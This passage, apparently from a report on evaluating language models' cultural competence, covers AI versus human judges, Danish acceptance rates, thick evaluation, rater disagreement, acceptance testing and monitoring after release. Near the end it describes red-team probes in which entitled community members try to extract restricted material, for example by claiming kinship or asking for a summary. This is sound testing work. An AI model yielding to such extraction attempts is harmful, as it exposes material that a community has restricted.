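| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| amaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

The amaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among raters doesn't easily explain why the AI judges did so much worse for the amaXhosa than for the Luo. An AI judge that works for one community needs to be checked again before another community relies on it.

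AI judges are more dependable when there is a definite answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), they agreed with people about whether a riddle's answer was right almost as well as people agreed with each other. When two AI judges disagreed, people were more likely to disagree too, so a team can use these disagreements to decide where human review is most needed. In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers and AI judges both marked possible cultural errors, and native speakers then checked the ones the AI judges had marked. AI judges can usefully add to a person's list of errors in this way, as long as the person makes the final decision.

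### What Danish speakers accepted

In *DAKULTUR*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) asked 63 native speakers to write requests about Danish life, such as how to ask a manager for a raise. Three models answered each request, in shuffled order, and the participant who wrote it accepted or rejected each reply. This produced 1,038 verdicts.

All three models were versions of Llama 2 7B. Two were trained to follow instructions using examples translated into Danish. The third, SnakModel, was pretrained further on Danish text before it was trained to follow instructions.

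| Model | Danish question answering | Danish proverbs | Replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, translated instructions | 64.4 | 49.1 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, translated instructions | 62.5 | 57.3 | 15.0% |
| SnakModel | 64.7 | 71.1 | 42.4% |

The question-answering test barely separated the models. The proverb test put them in the right order, but a score of 71.1 was not enough to predict that Danes would reject most of SnakModel's replies. They almost never objected to its grammar and usually complained that the content was wrong or incomplete, so the acceptance rate measures knowledge more than style.

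People under 30 and people from the capital region accepted slightly more replies than others. This doesn't show that they were easier to please, because participants judged answers to their own requests, and different groups asked about different things. Women, for example, asked more about food and norms, while men asked more about politics and trivia. To find out whether members disagree, a team has to show several of them the same reply. The models are also old, and the researchers recruited mainly through universities.

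### The case for thick evaluation

An accept button can't record why a reply feels wrong. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink says that one eye closed, and a thick description says what the wink meant to the people involved. The researchers asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to write prompts for images of their own cultures. The participants commented on the images alone, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. They used five kinds of criticism, which might carry over to text like this:

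| Criticism | Example from the workshops | Possible counterpart in text |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape | A proverb has the wrong last word |
| Missingness | Pictures of an island never show a beach | Nobody in a Trackton scene competes to tell a story |
| Specificity | A sari comes from another region | A proverb belongs to a neighboring people |
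| Coherence | Women wear jewelry at a press club where they go to protest | A Roadville character tells a story that nobody invited |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard | Every speaker of AAE grew up poor |

A program can check a depiction of the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but it can't check most of the other criticisms this way. Even the participants sometimes couldn't explain an objection beyond saying "there's a vibe", and no marking scheme written in advance would include an objection like that.

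In the discussions, judges also corrected one another. In Pakistan, a participant from Skardu described celebrating Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. Another celebrated with music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A rater from Lahore working alone might have marked the egg contest as made up.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, want social scientists to help lead such work from the choice of question onward. After examining 20 benchmarks, they list six recurring faults:

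- relying on text from Western, urban internet users
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators stand for everyone
- reducing moral judgments to survey scales
- taking the majority's answer as the truth
- removing the context

The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand and did not show that repairing one would change how models rank. But a review before testing takes little effort and can catch mistakes that would otherwise affect hundreds of ratings. Someone who knew Heath's work, for example, would see at once that "make up a story" is an unfair test of Roadville's norms. Community members should still judge the replies after the reviewer has checked the test.

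### Cost and comparison

Critics usually object that such judgments are expensive and can't be compared across communities. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method is hard to scale. No team could repeat it after every update, because four hours with each of 37 people comes to 148 hours, or $3,700 at the $25 hourly rate in the idiom budget, before any preparation or analysis.

Scores from different communities are also hard to compare, because some judges may be more lenient than others. In the study by Abdoli and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 67% of the points on Egyptian culture and 17% on Iraqi culture, but the Egyptian experts were also more lenient, so the gap could reflect the model, the experts' marking or both. Ranking communities by acceptance rate would have the same problem. A team can avoid it by having the same people judge both the model and something else, such as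 an older version or replies that community members wrote.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) offers a partial solution to the burden of having community members judge images. The researchers worked with three disability communities, two in Kenya and one in the United States. In each community, a lead who had consulted other members rated up to 300 generated images, and the researchers trained a model, called a scorer, to imitate those ratings. On new images, the rank correlations between the scorers' ratings and the leads' were 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with near zero for the same model without the training. When used as filters, the scorers kept 69% to 90% of the images the leads had rated as good, but also 20% to 50% of those rated as bad.

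Those correlations are modest, and their advantage over the best existing measure was not statistically significant. A scorer also copies one person's blind spots. A team could reasonably use it to screen drafts between rounds of human judging, but shouldn't use it to decide that a system is ready.

### When members disagree

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 replies on which native Arabic raters differed most. Each had received both a 1 (strongly inappropriate) and a 5 (fully appropriate). An average can hide this kind of split, since five 1s and five 5s average 3, the same as ten 3s. Because these 50 replies are the extreme cases, they don't show how common such splits are.

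An average can also hide a minority's judgments. Suppose a team collects 200 verdicts on a system's Igbo, 160 from people in Imo, who accept the output 90% of the time, and 40 from people in Ebonyi, who accept it 50% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is 82%, although people in Ebonyi reject the output half the time. With only 40 verdicts, the Ebonyi rate is also uncertain, between about 35% and 65%. The team should recruit similar numbers from each group whose judgment it needs and report each group's rate separately. If it wants one figure for the whole population, it can weight the groups afterward.

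Who should judge depends on the question. Ordinary members of different ages and places can say whether an idiom sounds natural in a text message. Expert storytellers are needed to judge whether a performance is good, whether a departure from the usual plot is skillful or mistaken, and who may tell the story. But experts may defend a form that younger people have abandoned, so ordinary listeners should judge the storytelling too. Nobody should judge replies to scenes they wrote themselves.

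Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and each suggests a different way to handle a split:

- Extension: raters apply the developer's own standard. If the rule is that replies stay under 50 words, a disagreement is simply a mistake.
- Evidence: raters report on a fact, such as whether people in Ebonyi use an expression. Those in the best position to know should count for more.
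- Authority: raters have a right to decide. A hundred outsiders' votes can't give a model permission to tell a story that belongs to one family.

Cultural consensus theory, a statistical method that *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies to language models, estimates a group's shared answer, giving more weight to raters who usually agree with the rest. It also tests whether the group has one shared answer by checking whether the main pattern of agreement among raters is more than three times as strong as the next one.

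That test cannot show who is missing from a panel. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied it to panels of four AI personas for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed easily, even though a single model had generated all four personas. The weighting could also give Ebonyi speakers' judgments less weight because they are outnumbered. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the method that allows several valid group answers.

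A team should report several answers when community members disagree along regional, age or other recognizable lines and still disagree after talking it over. The system can then offer "in Ebonyi" and "in Imo" versions, or ask the user which one they want. If the disagreement disappears once someone explains an unfamiliar custom, one answer is enough.

### An acceptance test

Suppose the team behind the 300 idioms tests its model on the 100 it held back. For each idiom, it uses one scene where the idiom fits and one where it doesn't. The model and members of the community both write replies to all 200 scenes. Other members then accept or reject each reply without knowing whether the model or a person wrote it.

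They accept 164 of the model's 200 replies, or 82%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a rate *p* from *n* verdicts:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval here runs from about 76% to 87%. It assumes 200 independent verdicts, which is optimistic if ten people judged 20 replies each, because some people are stricter than others. Even a slight correlation (0.05) between one person's verdicts would widen the interval to about 73% to 88%.

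Whether 82% is good depends on how often members accept one another's replies. That rate may be well below 100%, as it was when native Persian speakers took the taarof test. Suppose the team decided beforehand that the model's rate may be at most 10 points below the members' rate, and that the whole interval for that gap must fall within this limit.

| Human replies accepted | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Result |
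|---|---|---|---|
| 184 of 200 (92%) | 10 points | 3 to 17 points | Fail |
| 168 of 200 (84%) | 2 points | −5 to 9 points | Pass |

The team had no human replies for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether 82% was a pass or a fail. The study of AI stories in India also lacked human replies.

Mockery needs its own limit, because 199 good replies don't make up for one that ridicules the reader. Sandoval and colleagues found such passages even from models with acceptable averages. If nobody objects to any of the 200 replies, the true rate of mockery could still be as high as 1.5%. To be reasonably sure that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 replies with no objections. An AI judge could help search that many, but people from the group concerned have to set its standard and check a sample of the replies it passes. In *Mod-Guide* (2026), for example, GPT-4 flagged nothing insensitive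 in a post in which a member of Bangladesh's Bengali majority belittled people demanding that the army leave the hills. An expert from an ethnic minority objected that this assessment ignored the experience of the Indigenous communities there.

One objection should be enough to start a discussion, even if everyone else accepted the reply.

The model should never disclose restricted material, and ordinary scenes won't test whether it does. People entitled to know the material should try to extract it, for example by asking for a winter story in July, claiming to be a relative or requesting a summary. They should work on a computer the community controls and keep the results from judges who have no right to see them. A single disclosure should stop the release, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

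### After release

None of these studies followed a system after its release, but some risks are predictable. Slang will change, and models often don't know the newest words, as Kim and colleagues found. Customs change too; an Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' study said that covering the head, as her mother and grandmother had done, was no longer usual among Punjabi women. A team could ask members every few months which expressions they have started or stopped using, and add new scenes to the test.

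A company may also update the model underneath the system. If acceptance then fell from 82% to 76% on 200 new scenes, chance could explain the drop. The team can detect a smaller change by testing both versions on the same scenes and having the same people judge the old and new replies together. Suppose 18 of the 200 replies change from accepted to rejected and 6 change the other way. The rate again falls by 6 points, but chance would produce an imbalance that large only about 2% of the time. Judging both sets on the same day matters because people aren't perfectly consistent. When the lead for one of the Kenyan communities rated images twice, the ratings agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect).

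Use by outsiders is harder to measure. An advertiser could use a model that writes good AAE to produce more of the imitation that Deas and colleagues found in training data. Reading every conversation would catch some of this but expose members' private talk. Location doesn't reliably identify outsiders either, since a user abroad may belong to the diaspora. A team can instead limit how much text one account can generate, give members a way to report misuse, and name the people who can suspend an account or shut the system down. These controls work only while the team runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads a published model can use it without them.
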